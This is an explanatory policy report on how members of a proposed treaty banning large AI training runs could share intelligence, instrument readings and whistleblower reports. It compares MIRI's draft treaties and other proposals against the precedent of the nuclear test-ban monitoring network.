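# Sharing intelligence among treaty members to detect prohibited AI development

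## What a treaty would prohibit and what its members could share

A treaty on prohibited AI development would forbid its member states to carry out or allow certain kinds of AI training or research. No such treaty exists, though several groups have published proposals since 2023. Members could check each other's compliance partly through computing sites that governments had declared and opened to monitors. Information about hidden sites and undeclared projects is harder to obtain. National intelligence services hold much of it, as do companies that sell chips or rent out computing power. Members would have to decide whether to pool this information and in what form. States have faced the same question over nuclear and chemical weapons, as have police and banks over money laundering.

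The treaty body is the international organisation that checks compliance with such a treaty. The main dispute is about how much information it should receive and from whom.

### What a ban would measure

Developers train an AI model by running data through a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers, while a program changes the numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve. This arithmetic runs on specialised chips, sometimes a hundred thousand at once. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures the speed of a chip or a site. Because sites use different chips, analysts convert their capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

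Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals from 2023 onwards and found that most would regulate models trained with more than some number of FLOP. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and more capable models may do more harm, so a FLOP count works as a first filter for potentially dangerous runs. Computing power is also practical to monitor, because few companies make the chips and an inspector can in principle count them. There is no standard measure of training data quality, and a model's abilities are hard to predict before it exists.

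Critics answer that scaling laws describe past models and may not hold for the next one. Researchers also disagree about which operations to count, since developers use computation after the main training run too, for further training ("post-training") and for running the finished model. As algorithms improve, the same ability takes fewer FLOP, so a fixed threshold would miss more and more models with that ability, and the treaty's members would have to keep lowering it. A 2023 draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study such thresholds, think a revision every couple of months may be necessary.

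Proposals already disagree widely on how low the thresholds should start. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Developers may not proceed above a strict threshold, and above a lower one they need a licence or must accept monitoring.

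| Proposal (2025 versions) | Strict limit on a training run | Strict limit on a site's speed | Licensing or monitoring starts at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | none | 10²² FLOP, or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

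The strict limits proposed for training differ by up to a factor of a thousand. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (Bello, 2026, *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*). Scher and colleagues would forbid runs a tenth of that size. Positions have also changed over time. Miotti's 2023 draft with Wasil put the threshold at 10²¹ FLOP, a millionth of the strict limit in *A Narrow Path*.

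The threshold also determines who is able to break the treaty and how hard they would be to find. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, a hundred H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine and a half months. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times as much, in the same time would take 100,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, which implies 100 megawatts for the larger site and 0.1 megawatts for the smaller one. The smaller site would fit in a shipping container.

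### Who might break it

A state that wants to cheat can build a hidden site, a computing facility it conceals from the treaty body. The state controls the land, the airspace and the electricity company, and can turn inspectors away. Outsiders would learn of such a site from satellites, intercepted messages, defectors, or chips missing from the supply chain.

A non-state group, such as a company or a criminal network, lacks that protection unless a government provides it. It can rent chips from a cloud provider, buy them, or pool small lots in several places. Each method leaves records with a business, such as a customer account or a bank transfer, and a government that knows where to look can search the premises. But the records may be in one country, the group in another and the chips in a third, and the law in any of these countries may forbid sharing the records.

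Both routes to chips, physical and remote, seem to work already. In the newspaper column *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) attributes most of China's computing power to smuggled or remotely accessed American chips. If that is even roughly right, American export controls have not closed either route, and a group that needed only a hundred chips would have an easier time getting them than a national industry.

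The two kinds of violator can overlap. A government may shelter a company that breaks the rules, or may never learn of the violation. Bello stresses that developers often keep their most capable models for internal use, where outsiders cannot see them. A company could therefore run a forbidden job in a known data centre, and satellite searches for hidden buildings would not detect it.

### What members could share

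Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, tracking new chips into monitored sites, and finding undeclared chips. Intelligence matters most for the third job because, they observe, monitors without it see only the computing power that owners choose to show.

Governments could share several kinds of information, some far more readily than others. They would share readings from monitored sites most readily. Instruments at a declared site can record power draw and network traffic, tamper-proof cameras can watch the machines, and inspectors can rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match. The host has agreed to all of this and knows where the instruments are. The readings may reveal commercial secrets, but they reveal nothing about anyone's spying. They cover only sites where someone has installed instruments.

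Secret intelligence covers what the other sources do not. A state's own remote collection, such as satellites and signals interception, is called national technical means when the state uses it to check compliance with a treaty. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to check each other's compliance this way and not to interfere with each other's collection. Neither had to show the other its satellite images. Human sources are another kind of secret intelligence, and often the only kind that can explain what a building is for.

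Governments are reluctant to share such material because doing so can expose their sources and methods, the people and techniques behind it. If an intelligence service quotes an engineer's private message, the engineer's government learns that someone is reading those messages, and later ones will be sent through another channel. Exposure can also endanger human sources. Services therefore share intelligence under originator control, which bars the recipient from passing on or using a report without the consent of the state that supplied it. A treaty body could hold a report that names a warehouse and still lack permission to tell its own inspectors why they were going there, let alone to tell the state that owns the warehouse.

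In court, the prosecution must usually show where a piece of evidence came from and who handled it, and the defence must be able to challenge it. Cloud logs, bank records, seized machines and witnesses can meet this test. Intercepted communications often cannot, because the intelligence service that intercepted them will not let anyone explain under oath how it did so. But the same information can also exist in a form that a court will accept. If a service intercepts an invoice, for example, police can use a court order to obtain the seller's own copy. Much practical cooperation consists of using secret intelligence to work out where to look for such evidence.

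Published proposals differ on which of these sources they would use. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellite surveillance, five protect whistleblowers, and four include human intelligence or interviews. Only two mention signals intelligence, two mention financial intelligence, and two include a know-your-customer rule, which would require cloud providers to identify their customers.

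### From signal to penalty

Suppose an analyst in one member state notices a cooling plant too large for the warehouse beside it. This signal proves little on its own, since cryptocurrency mines need cooling too. Analysts compare it with other information, perhaps a second state's record of a chip shipment that never reached its buyer. If an AI site then seems more likely than the innocent explanations, a member can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Six of the eight proposals provide for these inspections. Whoever has the authority considers the inspectors' report, or the accused state's refusal to let them in, and decides whether to make a finding, which is a formal decision that a violation took place. A penalty may follow, such as trade sanctions or the loss of access to chips.

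The chain has the same steps when the target is a private group, but different organizations carry them out. The signal may come from a cloud provider or from a financial intelligence unit, the national office that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions and exchanges them with its foreign counterparts. Police carry out the inspection, and a court makes the finding and imposes a sentence as the penalty.

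More people have to see the information at each step from analysis to enforcement. A few cleared analysts can assess a signal, but inspectors need an address, and once they arrive the host knows that somebody suspected it. Governments that vote on a finding will want reasons, and a defendant can demand to see the evidence. The intelligence service that supplied the secret wants to keep the audience small, so at some point members have to replace the secret with evidence they can show. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open who would run the system, what would trigger a response and how members would settle disputes.

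### Where things stand in December 2026

The closest governments have come to promising to share such intelligence is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits governments, researchers and developers to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". It recognises the value of timely reports, including between governments, on serious cyber and AI control incidents and other "material precursor signals of serious ...". Governments also undertake to give whistleblowers confidential channels. The signatories did not set up a mechanism for this cooperation and got only as far as "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

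Sharing alerts of this kind falls short of detecting violations. A developer might report something that went wrong for it, but no developer would report its own forbidden training run. The Paris Call also sets no limit on development that anyone could violate. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version from the following day adds verification but gives no method for it.

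Six countries signed Macron's Paris Call at first. By 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the original signatories, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. A separate Finnish and Norwegian appeal, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, has signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission. It proposes an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Bello objects that states cannot act together on a threshold that they have not jointly defined and do not know has been crossed. A ban would face the same objection.

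On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) discussed the request alongside the rivalry between the United States and China and called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream". Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that countries need common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and warned that military uses of AI are within reach of armed groups as well as states. Guterres did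 not propose a ban in any of these remarks, and he leaves office at the end of December.

Intelligence agencies have also become involved in AI policy in their own countries. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October President Donald Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Later that month Britain's domestic security service, MI5, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which Mahmood describes. Both are national bodies, and neither gives other governments a right to its findings. Allied services may already exchange reports on foreign AI projects under their general intelligence-sharing agreements, which are largely secret.

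Governments also cannot share information they do not collect. In 2025 the US government revoked an order that had required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and China's final 2023 rules on generative AI exempted the unreleased systems that an earlier draft had covered, as Bello recounts.

### Three designs for sharing

In one design, members would give their intelligence to a central agency within the treaty body, which would analyse it and decide where to send inspectors. In another, members would share instrument readings but not secret intelligence. In the third, national authorities would hold the intelligence, exchange it with partners they chose, and act on it under their own law.

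Which option looks best depends on questions that evidence can help answer: whether members can find a state's hidden data centre, whether cloud and network records would expose a private group, and whether governments would trust an international body with secrets. It also depends on whether shared information could justify sanctions against a state or convict a person in court.

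## The case for a central agency that receives members' intelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wrote the two fullest drafts of a treaty with a central agency. MIRI expects that an AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods, so its drafts aim to stop every attempt anywhere. It published the earlier text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the book treaty), on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI acknowledges there that the drafters are not policymakers and do not know international law well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (the November agreement), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), is a revised version. The two texts set the same limits on training and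 share most of their wording, but they differ over who receives information and who decides what to do about it.

The book treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all members, an executive council of 15 and a technical secretariat. The agency would maintain the limits on AI development, do most of the checking and collect confidential intelligence from members. The authors argue that its technical staff could decide quickly, and that members would come to trust one another by working together. But they accept that an agency this strong needs much trust from the start. Governments may refuse to give it so much authority, or suspect that its most powerful members control it.

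The paper therefore mentions a looser arrangement, in which the agency keeps only the jobs that need a central body. Scher and colleagues adopted this arrangement in the November agreement. Its treaty body, the Coalition Technical Body, mostly coordinates, while the United States and China each check compliance with their own intelligence services. With this revision, MIRI moved some way from a central agency towards national control.

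### A register to check tips against

Both drafts would give the treaty body a list of its members' AI sites. Within 120 days after the treaty takes effect, each member would have to find every cluster on its territory with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring it into a declared site. It would then send the treaty body a register of the chips' location, type, number and any serial numbers. Members would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any chip transfer 14 days ahead.

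The register of declared AI chips is a good reason for members to send their intelligence to a central agency. An intelligence service that spots racks of AI chips in a warehouse cannot tell whether the owner has declared them unless it also has the register. The agency, which holds the register, could look up the address in minutes.

The drafts also reduce what the intelligence has to prove. A cluster above the limit breaks the treaty if it is outside a declared site, whatever its owner uses it for. Unauthorised training beyond the limits automatically counts as an attempt to create superintelligence, which both drafts define as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors at a hidden site would therefore have to count chips, without anyone needing to prove a motive.

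### What members collect and what they hand over

Article X of both drafts begins with members' own intelligence work, which it calls "a key source of information" for the treaty body. Each member would use its national technical means to check the others, within generally recognised principles of international law. These means are defined broadly to include satellites, aircraft, signals interception and "cyber" capabilities. The last of these could in practice mean breaking into a foreign company's computers.

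Members also promise not to interfere with one another's collection and not to use deliberate concealment that impedes it. MIRI took this language from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it fits satellite surveillance better than hacking, because a country can leave a missile field uncovered but can hardly leave a data centre's network open to foreign spies. Neither draft explains whether closing a security hole would count as interference, or whether an ordinary data centre roof, which hides the equipment inside, would count as deliberate concealment.

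Under *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the treaty body "will be ready to receive this information", but members need not spy or share what they learn. The strongest duty to report is in Article IV, which requires a member that discovers a training run above the limits to tell the treaty body and halt the run. A government can normally halt only runs on its own territory, so this duty does little to make members share intelligence about other countries.

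MIRI decided against giving the agency its own spies or satellites, partly because no treaty has ever required an international body to build an intelligence service good enough to reassure its members. MIRI also thinks such a service is unnecessary because superintelligence would threaten every state, so each already has a strong incentive to watch for it.

The first reason is persuasive. The second explains why states would collect intelligence, but not why they would share it. An intelligence service that finds a rival's hidden site may prefer to keep monitoring it, or its government may want to settle the matter privately. The argument also depends on governments believing in the danger. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A government could agree with this and still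 continue its own project if it thought that project was safe.

Members also differ in their capacity to gather intelligence. In an online post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI concedes that smaller countries have less intelligence infrastructure and would find monitoring expensive relative to their economies. An agency that gathered no intelligence itself would mainly see what a few large intelligence services chose to send it.

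Inside the treaty body, an Information Consolidation division would receive these reports and protect any commercial, industrial, security and state secrets in them. The authors write that its confidentiality must be strong enough to convince intelligence services that the risk to their methods is minimal, and they advise it to avoid collecting sensitive material where possible. They model the division on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has received satellite images and documents from governments. MIRI's commentaries also cite the precedent of originator control, which lets a state that supplies a report forbid the recipient to pass it on. Neither version of Article X includes this rule, so states would have to rely on the division's general promise to protect their secrets.

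### Whistleblowers

Both drafts also treat individuals as a key source of intelligence. They protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else who in good faith gives the treaty body or a member government credible evidence of a violation. The same protection covers relatives and close associates whom the disclosure puts at risk. Members must prevent retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting, cancelled visas, imprisonment and violence, and no one may enforce a confidentiality agreement against a protected disclosure. The treaty body runs a confidential channel that accepts anonymous reports, and members set up national channels that connect to it. Members also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, provide safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate secure transit. A member that mistreats a whistleblower, or reveals a protected name without authority,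 violates the treaty.

MIRI included these provisions because intelligence services may be unable to see inside a rival's military facility, and because the nuclear safeguards it took as a model do not explicitly protect informants. It found precedents for the asylum clause in American law. The CIA Act of 1949 let the United States admit up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to weapons scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. Neither draft offers informants a reward. MIRI considered one and noted that people might see it as paying citizens to turn against their own countries.

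A whistleblower who exposed a hidden site would depend for protection on the state running it, and asylum abroad helps only someone who can leave. Still, a large secret project needs many staff, and a government could not be sure all of them would keep quiet. Scher and colleagues put the number of researchers at top AI companies at about 5,000, few enough for foreign officials to keep track of a good share of them.

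Article IX of the proposed treaty would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers who used to work in restricted fields or now work in closely related ones. The researcher's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Few researchers would describe a secret government project with an official of that government in the room, so the anonymous channel would probably produce more information than the interviews.

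### Challenge inspections

A member with credible information about a suspected site can ask for a challenge inspection. The Information Consolidation division's own analysis can also lead to one. The executive council may then ask any government for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. Once the council calls an inspection, the host country must give access within 24 hours. During that time, officials from another member may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave it. The host and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors, who tell the council only what is relevant to the treaty. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

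These terms suit large sites much better than small ones. Nobody can empty a hall of 10,000 chips in a day, but sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which a van could carry. For a cluster just above the limit, the search at the gate matters more than the visit, and foreign officials would have to reach it within hours in a country whose government controls the airport. A day is also long enough to delete the records of a training run.

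The limit of 20 visits protects a country from harassment, but a government that is violating the treaty could use up the visits by making innocent buildings look suspicious. MIRI does not explain how it chose the number.

The procedure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives each member the right to request an inspection on another's territory (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *CWC Treaty Article IX*). The Director-General of the convention's organisation draws up a special list of inspectors for these inspections from its routine inspection staff (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*). MIRI's treaty body would also keep lists, which would have to be final before any dispute began. Otherwise, a host could easily use up the 24 hours by objecting to names after the council's decision.

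In both MIRI drafts, an inspection goes ahead only if the council votes for it, and neither draft bars the accused state from voting. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accused state nor its accuser can vote.

### Who would see what

| | Book treaty | November agreement |
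| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first; it can expand |
| Approval of an inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Reports on declared training runs | The agency keeps them confidential unless it finds a violation, and then informs all members | The treaty body shares them with the United States and China |
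| Intelligence sent to the treaty body | The Information Consolidation division holds it, and the council considers what bears on a case | The United States and China receive all of it, unfiltered |
| Members outside the council | Each has a vote in the conference, which considers compliance cases | The council may invite chosen states to its discussions and show them sensitive information |
| Regular budget | All members contribute | Council members pay |

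In the book treaty, a suspect on the council has one vote, so it can block an inspection only if seven other governments oppose it or abstain. The drawback is that fifteen governments have to learn enough about a tip to vote on it. Five of the ten elected seats change hands every year, so as many as fifty governments could hold those seats over a decade. A permanent member under suspicion would also hear of the request before the 24 hours began.

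Under the November agreement, far fewer countries would receive the intelligence, and the need for consensus would be a much worse problem. If American intelligence found a hidden site in China, both an inspection and a formal finding that China broke the treaty would need China's consent. Either country could also block both steps to protect a close ally. The council would work well against a state that neither country wished to defend, but badly against one of the two countries themselves, which is the case that worries the other most. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the two countries, so the problem may last.

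Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement because it reflects where power over AI lies. No agreement can work without the United States and China, and neither would be likely to sign one that let others send inspectors into its military sites. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own judgement anyway, as the parties did under the American-Soviet missile treaties, and they value the redundancy of having each run an independent verification effort, as paragraph 4 of Article X requires.

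On this view, a suspected government can offer an inspection to clear its name, and refusing one counts against it. A refusal is only weak evidence, though, because an innocent government might also refuse in order to protect military secrets. A right to a fixed number of inspections each year, which the United States or China could use without the other's consent, would fit the paper's reasoning better. The limit of 20 could be that number if the council gave up its vote.

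Paragraph 4 also requires the treaty body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, and forbids it to "filter or withhold" any of it. If the United States gave the treaty body an intercepted message about a Chinese project, China would receive the message. Each of the two would therefore send only what it was willing to let the other read, and keep the rest for its own effort.

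Whistleblowers would face a greater danger. If an engineer in China reported a secret site to the treaty body, the Chinese government would also receive the report. Another paragraph of the same article lets the treaty body disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, and the draft does not specify which rule prevails. Even with the name removed, a detailed report may reveal who wrote it. Exempting whistleblowers' reports from paragraph 4 could fix this.

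Members outside the council would give far more information than they received. A developer in France that wanted to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP would have to report all its training code and data to the treaty body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could not remove data or storage devices, but the developer would still be showing its methods to the governments of its two main competitors. Under the book treaty, the same developer would report to an international agency that keeps the material confidential, and the run would be approved automatically if the agency did not respond within 30 days.

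The registers also raise a security question. They contain the location of every large cluster in every member state, and under the November agreement both powers would receive them. The commentary on the book treaty points out that concentrating equipment at a few sites makes it easier to strike. It gives the example of Iran, which agreed in the 2015 nuclear deal to keep its working centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow. Israel and the United States attacked both sites in June 2025. Governments would take those attacks into account when deciding how much to declare.

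### Disputes and the use of force

Article XI lets a member raise a concern directly with another member without first seeking an inspection, while informing the executive council and the head of the treaty body. The other state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within 5 days. If that does not settle it, the council can examine the case, ask the technical staff for documents, hold closed technical sessions or consider an inspection. If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, order the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII.

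The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 10 days for a clarification, and a state that still has doubts 60 days after taking its request to the council may ask for a special session of all members. MIRI shortened these deadlines so that a frightened government might wait for a ruling before acting alone. MIRI thinks even 5 days may be too long. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days and that 1,000 would take about 12. They assume a faster number format and more efficient use of the chips than the earlier estimate did.

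Article XII permits measures up to military force. A member may sabotage a project with a cyber operation, seize its chips or destroy them in an attack if there is credible evidence that a state or any other actor is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. This applies to members and non-members alike. Force is a last resort, and outside emergencies a member should first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An action must be necessary and proportionate, must limit harm to civilians where practical, and must end once the threat has gone. Members may not use it to change a government or take territory. Other members agree not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

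MIRI argues that states would take such actions anyway, as the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme suggest, and that clear rules deter violations and discourage misuse. It bases the right to act first on Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that a training run counts as an armed attack.

The rules set few requirements on evidence for such a serious step. The member that acts decides for itself whether its evidence is credible, and it can act without the council's approval and without showing the treaty body anything beforehand. It must publish a statement of its purpose, the activities and assets it is targeting, and the conditions for stopping, but it does not have to include the evidence.

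The council reviews the action afterwards. In the book treaty, it decides by majority and reports to the conference of all members. Under the November agreement, the United States or China could veto a finding against its own attack. Because the review comes after the action, a false report from a single intelligence service could lead to an air strike before anyone else had examined the report, which a central agency ought to prevent. The drafts could require a state to submit its evidence to the Information Consolidation division before using force, except in an emergency.

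### One report, step by step

Suppose Canadian analysts conclude that about 1,000 H100s are running in a former cold-storage warehouse in another member state that has no seat on the council. They have satellite images, a shipping record and an intercepted message.

Under the book treaty, Canada decides what to submit. It would probably send the Information Consolidation division the address, the images and the shipping record, but withhold the message. The division checks the address against the register and finds no entry. Members announce transfers 14 days ahead, so an honest owner's chips should already have appeared in the paperwork, and the missing entry is itself evidence.

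When Canada asks for an inspection, the 15 council members learn of the case. Article X sets no deadline for their decision, but elsewhere the draft gives the council 24 hours to look for consensus on substantive matters before it votes. If that rule applies here, the vote comes a day after the request and needs eight members in favour.

The agency then notifies the host, which has 24 hours to open the building. In the meantime, officials from the agency or a member state may search vehicles at the gate if they can reach the site. Inspectors approved by both Canada and the host count the chips and report to the council. The draft sets no deadline for their report or for the council's finding. If a majority finds a violation, the council can order the host to give up the chips, and the conference of all members considers the case.

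On this route, inspectors could be inside about two days after Canada's request. If Canada first raised its concern with the host, it might wait 5 days for a clarification and inspectors would arrive after about a week, giving the host all that time to move the chips. Either route could interrupt a run that had just begun on 1,000 H100s, which would take about 12 days. With 10,000 H100s, the run could finish before inspectors arrived even on the faster route, although they would still find the chips.

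Under the November agreement, Canada sends the same file to the treaty body, which passes all of it to the United States and China. Both countries must agree to the inspection. The council receives the results, and the treaty body gives both countries everything else it learns. If Canada has also raised a formal concern under Article XI, the council must give it "appropriate information", but the council decides what is appropriate, so Canada might learn little more than the outcome.

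If the cold store were in China instead, the Chinese government would read the Canadian file, see how much Canada knew and be free to refuse the inspection. A careful Canadian intelligence service would therefore not send the file. It would more likely raise the matter privately with the United States, with which it already exchanges intelligence, and the treaty body would have no part in the most important case.

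### Countries outside the treaty

Non-members could build superintelligence themselves, and members could use them to hide research that the treaty forbids at home. Article I requires members to assist reasonable measures against such projects, or at least not to impede them. Article X encourages but does not oblige members to watch non-members and support one another's intelligence collection. MIRI expects the burden to be heaviest at the start, with many countries to watch and few members to share the work, and this could discourage small countries from joining. It proposes that the United States and China do much of the early monitoring and that richer members help poorer ones with the cost.

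A non-member has not promised to admit inspectors or to leave foreign satellites alone. The council may ask it for information, but the country can refuse. Members would have to decide whether to apply pressure based on intelligence, without inspecting the suspected site. In MIRI's post, the pressure begins with withholding chips and chipmaking equipment and banning imports of the country's AI services. It then escalates to sanctions, cyber operations, and finally seizing or disabling hardware. Members would therefore have the weakest evidence against countries outside the treaty, even though those countries could face the treaty's harshest measures.

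### Other drafts

In the same year as the draft with Akash Wasil, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a ban on AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP but left the agency for later negotiation. Members would report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, share monitoring information "in good faith", and tell the relevant international authorities where their large concentrations of advanced hardware were located. Leaders would have a hotline for emergencies.

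The Security Council already exists, so members could start reporting at once. But any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto its resolutions, so a suspect among them could block action much as it could under the November agreement. The 2023 text would also require developers to share evidence of dangerous development and suspected violations through their own channel, whereas whistleblowers in MIRI's proposal choose whether to come forward. The 2023 text offers whistleblowers "appropriate protections" but doesn't mention asylum.

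*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, proposes setting up national institutions and laws first and international institutions in a second phase. An international agency created under this plan could start with national regulators' records, without waiting for intelligence services to trust it.

Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to their agreement, though they call it a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips at home and making limited declarations. Later they would exchange confidential annual reports on the purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centre locations of their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other of major training runs. Binding limits and the treaty body would follow. In the early exchanges, each government would share only facts it chose to declare about itself, so neither would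 have to reveal anything about its spying.

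## The case for sharing instrument readings instead of secrets

In the gradual route that Scher and colleagues sketched, governments begin by exchanging facts about themselves. Some researchers would base most of a treaty's verification on this kind of openness. Members would agree on a set of instruments, install them at one another's declared sites and share the results, so nobody would have a secret source to protect. A country without spy satellites would see the same results as the United States. A government that doubted a reading could test the instrument, which it cannot do with another country's informant.

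Two reports from July 2025 describe how this might be done. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features built into AI chips, taps on network cables, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The first three depend on equipment and hardly at all on informants. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think spying is of limited use for learning what a foreign state computes, though it can show how many chips or power stations the state is acquiring. Neither group would exclude intelligence from a treaty. Baker and colleagues think it could in principle check compliance by itself and would reinforce the other methods. The nuclear test ban already combines shared instruments with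 information its members collect themselves.

### The test ban's monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring stations record vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the ocean, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Host countries own and operate the stations under the authority of the Technical Secretariat of the CTBTO, the organisation that runs the network. The stations send their measurements to an International Data Centre, which analyses them and must give every member "all data, both raw and processed" (CTBTO, 2023).

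The data centre can report where and when an event took place and how strong it was, but the treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on whether it was a nuclear test to the member states. The organisation therefore never has to accuse one of its own members, and any government with a few seismologists can check its analysis. The drawback is that governments can look at the same data and disagree, or decline to say anything.

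Members may also use their own national technical means, and other members may not interfere with those means. A request for an on-site inspection can cite the network's data, technical information from a member's own collection, or both. A state can thus keep its own measurements secret until it wants an inspection. The clause on inspection requests covers only technical information, so a report from a human source could not support a request by itself.

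A worried member should normally first ask the other state for an explanation, and that state has 48 hours to reply. The member may also request an inspection straight away. The Director-General then notifies the suspected state within six hours and every other member within 24, and the suspected state has up to 72 hours to respond. The inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members vote for it, so 22 can block it by opposing it or abstaining. This threshold is still lower than the two thirds of all members needed for most of the council's decisions of substance, according to the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019).

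No council has ever held such a vote, because the treaty has not entered into force. The United States, China and several other states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. A preparatory commission runs the network anyway, so there is a long record of how well the network detects explosions, but no record of how members would handle a disputed one.

### North Korea's six tests

North Korea is the only country that has tested nuclear weapons this century. CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* describes how the organization's monitoring network recorded all six North Korean tests and gives figures for four of them.

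| Test | Stations that recorded it | Radioactive gas the network reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 October 2006 | more than 20 seismic stations | xenon in Canada, 7,500 km away, after two weeks |
| 25 May 2009 | more than 60 seismic stations | none mentioned |
| 12 February 2013 | 94 seismic and 2 infrasound stations | xenon in Japan and Russia |
| 3 September 2017 | more than 100 stations of all kinds | none mentioned |

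The first result is the most impressive. Only about 60 percent of the network existed in 2006, yet 22 of the 99 seismic stations then working detected the explosion, according to the Arms Control Association. American intelligence estimated the yield at less than a kiloton (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *North Korea Nuclear Weapons Activity*, 2017).

The network was also fast. In 2013 members had the data before North Korea announced the test. CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016) records that the fifth test took place at 00:30 universal time on 9 September 2016, and that the organisation briefed members eight hours later, at 10:30 Vienna time.

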